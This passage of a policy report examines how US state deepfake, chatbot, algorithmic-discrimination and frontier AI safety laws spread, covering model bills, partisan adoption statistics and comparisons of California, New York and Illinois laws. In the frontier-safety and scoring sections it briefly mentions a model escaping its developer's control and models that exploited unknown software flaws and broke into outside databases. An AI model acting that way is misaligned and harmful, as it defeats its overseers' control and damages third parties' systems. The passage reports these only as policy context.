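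California's 2019 law has a similar phrase. The state's 2024 definition, which Larkin quotes, covers media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". California could have drawn on its own earlier wording, so the resemblance is not evidence that it used ALEC's model. A researcher who found this language in another state's law would need to rule out Congress and California as sources before crediting ALEC.

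ALEC's drafting style makes borrowing hard to detect. Its model act leaves blanks for penalties and relies on each state's existing definitions of terms such as possession and nudity, so a legislator could follow it closely and add only a sentence or two to the criminal code. The act's structure may be easier to trace than its vocabulary, because two consecutive clauses both punish distribution, and an independent drafter would probably avoid that repetition.

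Some ALEC models begin as state legislation. Morabito writes that a Montana law helped inspire ALEC's Right to Compute Act. ALEC's *Right of Publicity and Malicious Deepfake Act*, a draft on its website in 2026, refers to a "state board of career colleges and schools" and to "allied offenses of similar import". Both phrases come from Ohio law, so the draft was probably adapted from an Ohio bill or statute. Other states could therefore adopt deepfake wording from Ohio before Ohio has passed a deepfake law.

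### Did the models cause states to act?

Shared text shows copying, but a legislature might have passed a law anyway and used the model bill only to save time. To show that a model bill caused adoption, researchers would need evidence that the state would have acted later or not at all without it.

New Hampshire's sponsors had a bill ready before the fake Biden robocalls of January 2024, which Larkin describes as a catalyst for the state's law. The legislature also had the fraud bill, which contained its own definition of a deepfake. Public Citizen's wording probably affected the content of New Hampshire's law more than its passage.

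Arizona enacted two election deepfake laws in May 2024, and only one has wording from the model bill. Alexander Kolodin, the Republican who sponsored the other, used ChatGPT to write its definition of a deepfake, according to a Guardian report that the blog Crooks and Liars (2024) quotes. His bill passed both chambers unanimously, so Arizona would have had a law without the model bill. Kolodin hoped that other states would copy his bill. Chatbots may complicate future studies of bill text, because two legislators who ask the same chatbot for a definition could get similar answers without reading each other's bills.

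An organisation can also influence a law without supplying its words, in ways that text-reuse software would not detect. When Michigan legislators introduced the state's bills, Public Citizen listed one of its staff as a contact in its press release *Michigan Introduces Legislation to Regulate A.I. in Elections* (2023). Michigan's law uses "materially deceptive media" rather than "synthetic media". In Oregon, Public Citizen (2024) urged a House committee to advance a bill that was already before it.

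The organisations may overstate their own influence. In *Policymakers must rush to put in place protections*, an email to supporters, Public Citizen wrote that 15 states had passed election laws with the group "leading the way". But five of the first 15 states had acted before 2024, earlier than the first dated mention of the group's model bill. Morabito notes that at least 46 states have enacted laws on sexual deepfakes since ALEC approved its model bills, but ALEC's article on Taylor Swift had listed ten states that already had such a law.

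The model bills also did not start the surge in deepfake bills, though they could have added to it. CAID counted 59 deepfake bills in 2023, and legislators introduced most of them before either organisation is known to have published a text. Researchers could learn more by searching failed bills for the eight phrases and asking sponsors where they got the text.

### The case for and against model bills

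Critics of model bills object that voters often don't know who wrote them. ALEC attracts particular criticism because companies help fund it and take part in the task forces that vote on its models. A legislator who introduces one of these models may be advancing a company's interests without saying so. This concern is weaker for laws against sexual deepfakes, which few companies have reason to oppose. However, ALEC's model acts protect online services from liability for what their users post.

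Supporters of model bills reply that many legislators are part-time and have little help. New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year, and few can spend weeks researching a new technology. A model bill gives them a complete text that they can change, as Arizona and New Hampshire did. Hertel-Fernandez's findings support both sides, because the legislatures that most need this help are also the least able to check the bills they receive.

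Copying can also spread legal problems. Stewart and Littau (2026) reviewed election deepfake laws when 20 states had them and concluded that most of the provisions they examined, including mandatory disclaimers and exemptions for satire, face significant First Amendment hurdles. If several states share a clause, a ruling against it in one state gives challengers an argument against it in the others.

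California's 2019 law required labels at least as large as the largest text on screen, and Washington's bill had the same rule. Public Citizen's model bill still included it in November 2025, despite the California ruling against a similar rule. By August 2026, after a ruling against Hawaii's law as well, Public Citizen had dropped the rule and required only that viewers could easily read the label. The rulings may have prompted the change, but Delaware, New Hampshire and Rhode Island had already enacted the old rule.

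A model bill also cannot supply the means to enforce a law. New Hampshire's Department of Justice told legislators that its election unit, when fully staffed, had two lawyers, two investigators and a paralegal. It had no specialised equipment or training for telling a deepfake from a real recording.

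## Have deepfake laws spread along party lines?

Deepfake laws don't fit the usual pattern for state laws well, in which party control has become the best predictor of which states adopt each other's laws. Nearly every state has an intimate deepfake law, whichever party governs it. Democratic states are somewhat more likely than Republican ones to have an election deepfake law, but the gap is small enough to be chance. In 2024, Democratic-run Delaware and Republican-run New Hampshire both worked from Public Citizen's model bill.

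### How party came to predict the spread of state laws

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, tracked when states adopted 602 policies between the 1950s and 2020. Most come from a database that political scientists built, and 53 come from economists' working papers. The policies cover 20 subjects, including education, abortion, guns and taxes.

The researchers fitted a hazard model. For each state still without a policy, they took the nearest third of the other states and checked whether more of them had adopted the policy than expected by chance. Their measure, which runs from −1 to 1, is the probability that chance alone would produce fewer nearby adopters minus the probability that it would produce more. For example, if 16 states have adopted a policy, the measure is 0.01 when 5 of a state's 15 nearest states are among them, which is about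 the number expected by chance, and 0.998 when 10 are.

DellaVigna and Kim built the same measure for states with similar populations and economies, states that voted similarly for president, and states under the same party's control. All four measures use the same scale, so their coefficients are comparable.

| Earlier adoption by states that are similar in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
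|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control, for states with a trifecta | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

From the 1950s to the 1990s, location was the best predictor overall, though not in every decade. Since 2000, the two political measures have mattered most. A coefficient of 0.64 means that a state's odds of adopting a policy nearly double when the measure rises from 0 to 1. States with divided governments showed no tendency to follow one another.

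State decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, have become more partisan. When states first joined it in the 1960s, how a state voted did not predict how soon it joined. The Affordable Care Act later offered to pay states nearly the full cost of extending Medicaid to more adults. The states that accepted were mostly Democratic, even though a larger share of people in Republican states stood to benefit.

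To test whether policies spread along party lines because voters in Democratic and Republican states now want different things, DellaVigna and Kim controlled for survey measures of voters' policy views and for migration between states, a rough guide to the flow of information. In the 33 states with enough survey data, the coefficient for similar presidential votes since 2000 fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while the coefficient for party control barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.55. They take this as a sign that parties are shaping policy from the top down.

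DellaVigna and Kim stress that most of their results are descriptive rather than causal. For example, states run by the same party may adopt the same law because a lobbyist visited all of them. Their one causal test is an event study, which tracks what happens before and after a state switches from divided government to a trifecta. They classified each policy as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral according to how its earlier adopters had voted for president.

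Between 1990 and 2020, states made 118 such switches. In the four years after a switch, the yearly chance of adopting a policy that suited the new governing party rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with policies that suited its opponents. That is a large effect, since the average chance of adopting any given policy was about 5 per cent a year. States with new trifectas were no quicker to adopt neutral policies. The 141 switches between 1950 and 1989 had no partisan effect.

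State laws have spread faster since 2000, but mainly laws adopted by 20 or fewer states. The share of policies with 11 to 20 adopters after ten years rose from 22 per cent for those introduced in the 1980s and 1990s to 37 per cent for those introduced since 2000. The share with more than 20 adopters rose only from 25 to 30 per cent, which could easily be chance. DellaVigna and Kim point out that laws with support from both parties are more likely to be adopted by more than 20 states.

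By that standard, deepfake laws look bipartisan. Only 7 of the 46 policies introduced since 2000 had more than 30 adopters after ten years, but both election and intimate deepfake laws had more than 30 within seven years.

### Which party governed the adopting states

The table below groups states by which party controlled them when they first passed each kind of law, or by which party controls them in 2026 if they have no such law. Nebraska, whose legislature is officially nonpartisan, counts as Republican because its governor is Republican. Alaska counts as divided because coalitions of both parties run its legislature.

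| Party control | Election law | No election law | Share with an election law | Intimate law | No intimate law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican trifecta | 13 | 10 | 57% | 21 | 1 |
| Democratic trifecta | 14 | 4 | 78% | 15 | 1 |
| Divided | 6 | 3 | 67% | 12 | 0 |

Party control does not decide whether a state regulates intimate deepfakes. The two states without a law are Ohio, which has a Republican trifecta, and New Mexico, which has a Democratic one. Of the nine states that MultiState records as acting by the end of 2023, five had Democratic trifectas and two had Republican ones. Democrats may have moved first, but nine states are too few to tell.

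The share of states with election deepfake laws is 21 percentage points higher among Democratic states than among Republican ones. Because there are so few states, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from a 7-point Republican lead to a 49-point Democratic lead. If party made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five.

States with divided governments were about as likely to have an election deepfake law as states under one party's full control (67 per cent against 66 per cent). A party with full control can pass a law without the other's help, so if support for these laws had come from only one party, divided states should have lagged. In DellaVigna and Kim's event study, divided governments did not lag in adopting neutral policies either.

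The timing of adoption is slightly more informative. The next table shows how many of the states that still had no election deepfake law passed their first one each year.

| Year | Republican trifectas | Democratic trifectas | Divided governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 of 21 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 11 |
| 2024 | 7 of 22 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| 2025 | 3 of 15 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| 2026 (to October) | 2 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 |

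Over the four years, the hazard of adoption was 0.32 for Democratic trifectas and 0.17 for Republican ones. The Democrats' odds of adopting in a given year were about 2.2 times as high, with an uncertainty range of 0.9 to 5.6. Most of the difference comes from 2023 and 2024, and part of it arose because Montana and North Dakota, both Republican trifectas, had no regular legislative session in 2024.

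### Testing the general pattern on election laws

DellaVigna and Kim's model can be applied to Ohio and Connecticut. At the start of 2025, 21 states had passed an election deepfake law. They included 8 of the 22 other Republican trifectas that Ohio might have followed, slightly fewer than the 9.4 expected by chance, so Ohio's party measure was −0.57. They also included 9 of the 14 other Democratic trifectas that Connecticut might have followed, more than the 6 expected by chance, so Connecticut's measure was 0.93.

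With the 2010s coefficient of 0.64, Connecticut's odds of adopting in 2025 should have been about 2.6 times Ohio's, other things being equal. Neither state passed a law. Among all states in their position, one of the six Democratic trifectas and three of the fifteen Republican ones adopted a law that year. These numbers show no sign of the predicted gap, but they are too small to rule it out.

DellaVigna and Kim also check whether a policy's first ten adopters resemble one another. The nearest equivalent for election deepfake laws is the first eleven, because six states passed them in March 2024. Democrats had trifectas in six of the eleven, Republicans had them in four, and Wisconsin had divided government. Of the 55 pairs among these states, 38 per cent had the same kind of party control, compared with 35 per cent of all pairs of states in 2024.

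DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of a hypothetical policy introduced by California in 2000, using the model to predict the first ten states to have it. With the coefficients for the 1990s, the policy spread mainly through the West. With those for the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and Democratic states in the Northeast, and was less likely to reach Utah and Arizona.

The election deepfake laws that states actually passed look more like the 1990s version. Six of the first eleven adopters were western states, including Republican Idaho and Utah, and none was in the Northeast. This regional pattern doesn't show that western states copied California, since Texas had acted before California. Several western legislatures also hold short sessions that end by early spring, so their laws would come first in any year when many states were acting.

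The best evidence of a partisan tilt comes from how states vote. In 2024, Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote averaged about 52 per cent in the 33 states with election deepfake laws and 57 per cent in the other 17. The adopters' average was nearly two points below the average for all states. DellaVigna and Kim treat a policy as neutral only if that gap is within one point, so election deepfake laws would probably count as slightly left-leaning by their rule. Intimate deepfake laws would count as neutral, because almost every state has one.

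### The states that have held out

Ten of the seventeen states without an election deepfake law are Republican trifectas: Arkansas, Georgia, Iowa, Missouri, Nebraska, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Carolina, West Virginia and Wyoming. According to Ballotpedia's *15 deepfake bills enacted so far this year* (2026), only Alaska, Missouri and Ohio had no deepfake law of any kind by April 2026. All three had Republican governors.

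At least one chamber has passed an election deepfake bill in six of these ten states, according to Public Citizen's tracker. Georgia's Senate and House both passed one in March 2025, but it failed in January 2026. Iowa's House passed bills in 2024 and 2026. Missouri's House passed one in 2024, and its Senate passed another in 2026. If Republicans opposed these laws as a party, the bills should have died earlier, so disagreement over details or lack of time seem more likely reasons for their failure.

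Democratic control hasn't guaranteed a law either. Connecticut, Illinois, New Jersey and Virginia are the four Democratic trifectas that have never enacted one. In Virginia, a Republican governor's opposition can't have been the only obstacle. The governor vetoed two bills that a Democratic legislature passed in 2025. Democrats then won the governorship, but another bill failed in March 2026 even though both chambers had passed it.

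In Louisiana, a Republican governor vetoed the 2024 bills, which a Republican legislature had passed. In Massachusetts, Democrats hold the governorship and large majorities in both chambers, but the two bills to replace the state's expired law failed in July 2026. Legislators introduced a new one in October.

Democrats also tend to control the more professional legislatures, which have longer sessions and larger staffs. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, ranked 43 legislatures by professionalism, and Democrats controlled six of the top ten but only one of the bottom ten. These resources could explain part of the Democratic lead on election deepfake laws. But Idaho, Kentucky and North Dakota all ranked in the bottom 15 and have passed such a law, so resources can't explain much.

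### Sponsors and votes

Bill sponsorship is a better guide to who wanted a law than which party runs the state. Ballotpedia found that of the 174 deepfake laws of all kinds that states enacted between 2019 and July 2025, 83 had sponsors from both parties, 47 had only Democratic sponsors and 34 had only Republican ones. The other ten fit none of these groups.

Bills with sponsors from both parties were also the most likely to pass. By 10 July 2025, legislators had enacted 28 per cent of that year's bipartisan deepfake bills, compared with 16 per cent of Republican bills and 11 per cent of Democratic ones. Bipartisan sponsorship may help a bill pass, but legislators may also find it easier to recruit sponsors from the other party for a bill that would pass anyway.

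Before 2025, Democratic trifectas had enacted 54 deepfake laws and Republican trifectas 43. In the first half of 2025, Republican trifectas enacted 37 and Democratic trifectas 15. Republican trifectas passed about 29 per cent of their bills, compared with about 10 per cent for Democratic trifectas. The mid-year cutoff exaggerates this gap because several large Democratic legislatures, including those of California and Massachusetts, were still in session in July.

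Some states' laws show how much sponsorship varies:

- In Arizona, a Republican sponsored one of the state's two election deepfake laws. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and a Democratic governor signed it.
- In Idaho, the Democratic minority leader co-sponsored the election law in a legislature with large Republican majorities.
- In Indiana, a Republican wrote the intimate deepfake law under a Republican trifecta.
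- In Maryland, all six sponsors of the 2026 election law were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

Public Citizen says election deepfake bills have had bipartisan support in every state where they passed. That presumably includes Maryland, so some Republicans there must have supported a bill that none of them sponsored. But the group campaigns for these laws and doesn't define "bipartisan support", which could mean a unanimous vote or a handful of votes from the other party.

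Final votes can also hide opposition, because legislators who dislike a bill may not want to be seen voting against a ban on fake pornography or fake campaign ads. Most members of both parties can vote yes even when one party clearly has more doubts, as Parinandi and colleagues found for consumer protection bills on AI.

### Do officials learn from the other party?

Partisan networks could matter even for popular laws if legislators only paid attention to states run by their own party. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2017) tested this with two experiments in national surveys of city officials. Officials read short descriptions of how other cities had dealt with zoning or home foreclosures, and could ask to learn more. The policies all involved more government intervention, which conservatives tend to dislike. The researchers varied whether the description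 called the policy a success or a failure, and whether it said Republicans or Democrats had adopted it.

Without any of these cues, liberal officials were more interested than conservatives. The gap closed when officials were told either that the policy was a success or that Republicans had adopted it. In either case, about two-thirds of conservatives wanted to learn more, according to Butler and colleagues' summary.

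Election deepfake laws may have been able to cross party lines partly because the first two states to adopt them, in 2019, were Texas and California, the largest Republican and Democratic states. Conservative legislators who were wary of regulating speech could point to Texas as a precedent, and liberals could point to California. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states that acted in 2023. If those had been the only examples, Republican legislators might have paid less attention.

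The experiment is a limited guide to state legislatures because its subjects were city officials, and it measured whether they asked to read about a policy rather than whether they voted for it. Deepfake laws also raise less ideological suspicion than zoning rules do, so there was less bias to overcome.

When states governed by the same party adopt the same laws, they haven't necessarily learned from each other. *How do public officials learn about policy* points out that these governments often represent voters with similar demands, so they may try the same policy at about the same time without any contact. In adoption data, this looks identical to learning. The slight Democratic lead in adopting election deepfake laws could come from Democratic voters being more worried about misinformation, even if no Democratic legislator looked at another state's law.

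### How AI policy became more partisan

The parties' agreement on deepfakes may not last. *How new issues become polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how AI became a partisan issue, using four AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022, none of them a deepfake law, and a survey of state legislators.

The survey went by email to all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received 129 replies from 44 states, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. The two parties agreed on general aims. About 65 per cent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (70 per cent) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

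Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about methods. Among Democrats, 67 per cent supported formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own expertise in AI. The gap was wider still on some uses of the technology. For example, 51 per cent of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans.

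The four laws show what turned agreement into conflict:

| Law | What it did | How legislators voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened the software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | Required consent before AI analysed job interviews, then added reporting on applicants' race | Both parties in favour in 2019, some Republicans against in 2021 |
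| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their pricing for discrimination | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Restricted facial recognition by police and schools | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free from bias. When opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, the Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and argued for transparency instead. Illinois, by contrast, added race to a bill about consent and lost some Republican votes.

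Who testified also mattered. On insurance, industry groups and civil rights and consumer organisations opposed each other, and no academics spoke. On facial recognition, six academics supported the bill and only two industry witnesses opposed it. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI policy stays bipartisan while legislators treat it as a new technical problem and choose mild remedies, but becomes partisan when sponsors link it to an existing dispute or when industry organises against it.

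Most deepfake laws avoid these triggers. Intimate deepfake laws extend criminal bans that both parties already support, and labels on campaign ads are a mild remedy that legislators know from older rules. Few businesses lose money from either kind of law. But four cases can only suggest a pattern, and the researchers looked only at bills that passed, so they would have missed disputes that killed a bill.

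### Could the same kind of law hide party differences?

Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement can be a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat may vote for a disclosure rule as a first step towards stricter regulation, while a Republican votes for the same rule to prevent it. The parties could also agree that there should be a law but write different ones. Counting laws would not show this disagreement, because a state that bans election deepfakes and one that requires a label both count as adopters.

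Ryan counts four states that have banned some election deepfakes even with a disclosure, evidently California, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas. Democrats controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in three of them when the bans passed. The exception, Republican Texas, has the oldest ban. However, if the four bans had been distributed at random among the 33 adopting states, there would have been about a one in five chance of at least three being in states under full Democratic control.

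Penalties are harder to compare. Maryland, a Democratic state, has a longer maximum prison sentence than Republican Louisiana and Texas, but three laws are too few to tell whether either party is consistently tougher.

The wording of the laws is more direct evidence against separate party networks. Delaware and New Hampshire share text across party lines, and Democratic Oregon's law shares a distinctive phrase with Republican Idaho's. ALEC recommended no model election bill, so Republican legislators who wanted one had to look elsewhere.

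The parties are most likely to differ over duties for online platforms. In 2024 California required large platforms to remove some election deepfakes and, according to Ballotpedia, to label other fakes and give residents a way to report them. CAID describes a newer group of bills that would make platforms liable for failing to remove reported deepfakes in time, and its examples come from California, New Jersey and New York, all Democratic trifectas. Such bills formally regulate an industry that has the money to fight back, and this kind of regulation divided the parties over insurance in Colorado. Platform bills have also had trouble in Democratic legislatures. Vermont enacted a labelling law in March 2026, but a separate platform bill failed there two months later.

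## What does diffusion research predict for state AI safety laws?

Most deepfake laws punish the people who make or share fakes, while AI safety laws put duties on the companies that build or use AI. Those companies can lobby, sue or offer to write the bill themselves. The spread of AI safety laws therefore shows whether the traits that helped deepfake laws spread still matter when an industry has money at stake.

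States have tried three main kinds of AI safety law. A chatbot safety law requires companies to protect users, especially children, from harmful conversations. An algorithmic discrimination law covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A frontier safety law places safety, reporting or transparency duties on developers of the most capable AI models. By autumn 2026, twelve states had a law on companion chatbots and three had a frontier safety law. Colorado had passed the best-known broad law on algorithmic discrimination, but replaced it before it took effect.

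### Frontier safety laws

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 required annual independent audits, gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, and set penalties of up to 30 per cent of a model's computing costs, according to *California’s SB 53*, an analysis by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires no audits, allows 15 days for incident reports, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after the tech industry lobbied them.

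SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies design their own safeguards, and the state checks what they disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy.

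New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that, unlike SB 53, the bill applied to companies that spent over $100 million a year on computing, barred them from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments became law in March 2026 and replaced most of these provisions with California's approach. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a "Sacramento Effect" in *The new frontier*.

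Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the bill was modelled on the California and New York laws. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison and on the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
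|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Report before releasing a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
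| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with anonymous internal reporting |
| Disclosure of who owns the developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Other states have copied California's basic design and New York's details. The New York and Illinois laws both use California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its requirement that developers publish safety frameworks. Illinois took its reporting deadline, penalties and ownership disclosure from New York. Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees, which must come from California's law because New York's has none. No state has copied New York's original ban on deploying dangerous models.

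New York legislators could not have learned from SB 53's results, because California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, the same month they introduced their amendments. They knew, however, that SB 53 had passed despite industry lobbying and that the governor had signed it after vetoing its predecessor, so they may have learned what was politically possible. They also had a reason to coordinate with California, since conflicting laws would have been awkward for companies that operate nationally.

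Legislators in several other states have proposed frontier AI laws. In 2026, bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah combined catastrophic risk with child safety, according to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*. Three of those four states are Republican-led, so interest is not confined to Democrats. But Utah's bill failed, as JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) noted, and all three states with such a law had Democratic trifectas. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

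### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado enacted SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, in 2024. It gave developers and users of "high-risk" AI a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users also had to document impact assessments, and developers had to publish the risks of their products. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law, then asked legislators to rework it so that it would not hamper new technology, but that they failed to agree on changes in a 2025 special session and only postponed enforcement to 30 June 2026.

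Legislators replaced the law with SB 26-189 that May, before the new deadline. The replacement is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Companies must tell people when they use automated technology to make an important decision about them. Anyone who gets an unfavourable result is entitled to an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human to review the decision. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that individuals can't sue under the law and that, until 2030, companies usually have 60 days to fix a violation.

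Businesses have continued to oppose Colorado's AI regulation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the original law in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules before applying them (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Technology and banking groups also objected, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

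Other states have not followed Colorado's original approach. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Legislatures have been more willing to pass narrower rules. At least six new laws in 2026 restricted how health insurers use AI, including laws in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Legislators may have learned from Colorado that a general duty provokes opposition from many industries at once, but they could not have learned whether it reduces discrimination, because nobody has ever had to comply with it.

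### The 2026 wave of chatbot bills

A companion chatbot is one that maintains something like a personal relationship with its user. California and New York passed the first laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counts five states with chatbot laws in 2025, but it includes laws with other aims, such as Maine's ban on businesses passing off a chatbot as a person.

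In 2026, legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, ten more states had companion chatbot laws: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Tobey, Carr and Atleson compared all twelve state laws in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Every law requires the provider to tell users they are talking to AI and to direct those who express suicidal thoughts to help. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors.

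Six of the ten new states had Democratic trifectas and four had Republican ones, counting Nebraska as Republican. Brennen's broader count of "companion-chatbot or similar laws" in 2026 adds four Republican trifectas, for a total of six Democratic and eight Republican. Brennen also found that Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight.

Some of the similarity between these laws comes from companies. In March, the AI publication Transformer reported in *Six states, one playbook* that six states were considering similar chatbot bills and that a Google representative had suggested changes to Hawaii's. By September, all of these states except Arizona had a companion chatbot law. That month, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that tech companies were trying to write safety rules that exempted some of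 their main products. Advocates have also written a model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), which would require independent safety testing and give companies a duty of care.

*2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's. But Idaho's legislature passed its bill in early April, before Nebraska enacted its law on 14 April. Idaho must have worked from Nebraska's bill while it was still pending, or both states used a common source. A model based on enactment dates would show Nebraska following Idaho.

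California and New York have since gone further. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. In October Hochul signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging secrecy. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) reports a policy analyst's view that either law could become a model for other states in 2027.

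### Scoring the laws

Diffusion research links five traits to laws that spread widely: public salience, simplicity, low cost, fit with existing law and weak organised opposition. *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* supports the link for simplicity and fit. Results on salience vary, and the evidence on low cost and weak opposition comes more from studies of individual laws.

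In the table, 2 means the trait clearly favours spread, 1 means it partly does, and 0 means it hardly does or works against spread. The scores are judgements rather than measurements.

| Trait | Intimate deepfakes | Election deepfakes | Chatbot safety | Algorithmic discrimination | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Simplicity | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low cost | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
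| Fit with existing law | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak organised opposition | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Both kinds of deepfake law are simple and well publicised. Laws on intimate deepfakes also extend older criminal laws and have few opponents. Election deepfake laws do worse on both counts, because they conflict with free speech protections and because satirists and X have challenged them in court.

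Chatbots also get plenty of news coverage. Parents have sued AI companies over teenagers' suicides, and eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it harmed children and deceived adults. Algorithmic discrimination is less visible, because rejected job applicants rarely learn what part software played. Frontier risks have become more concrete, but most voters have not felt the effects. Ziosi points to models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases.

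Telling users that a chatbot is not human is as simple as labelling a fake, but estimating their ages and detecting a crisis are harder. Colorado's attorney general had to ask the public how much influence software must have on a decision before the state's law applies. Illinois's frontier law requires large developers' frameworks to cover ten topics. Frontier laws also rely on a computing threshold that few legislators could explain, and a legislator who copies California's text still has to defend it in committee.

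Deepfake laws mostly use prosecutors and courts that states already have. Chatbot laws cost more because companies must build new safeguards, though most of those companies are based elsewhere. Algorithmic discrimination laws affect employers, banks, landlords and hospitals in every legislator's district. Only a few developers meet the thresholds in frontier AI laws, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says much of SB 53 codifies what large companies already claim to do. But a state needs experts to judge the developers' reports, and New York and Illinois charge developers fees to help pay for that work.

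Chatbot laws are based partly on consumer protection law, though their rules on how a chatbot talks to users are new. Discrimination is already illegal in every state, but Colorado's requirement for impact assessments had little precedent. Laws on frontier AI models have almost no equivalent in older state law.

Google has tried to shape chatbot bills rather than stop them all, so opposition to those bills is real but limited. Many industries oppose rules on automated decisions. Frontier developers lobbied hard against California's bills, but *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reported that Illinois's bill passed with broad support. Critics had less to oppose as the frontier legislation became milder. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

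The totals put the laws in roughly the same order as their adoption so far. This is weak evidence that the traits matter, because it is easy to justify a low score for a law that has already failed to spread. The equal weights are also arbitrary, and the one-point gap between algorithmic discrimination and frontier laws is not meaningful. Comparing the scores with what states do next will be a better test.

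### Competition for AI investment

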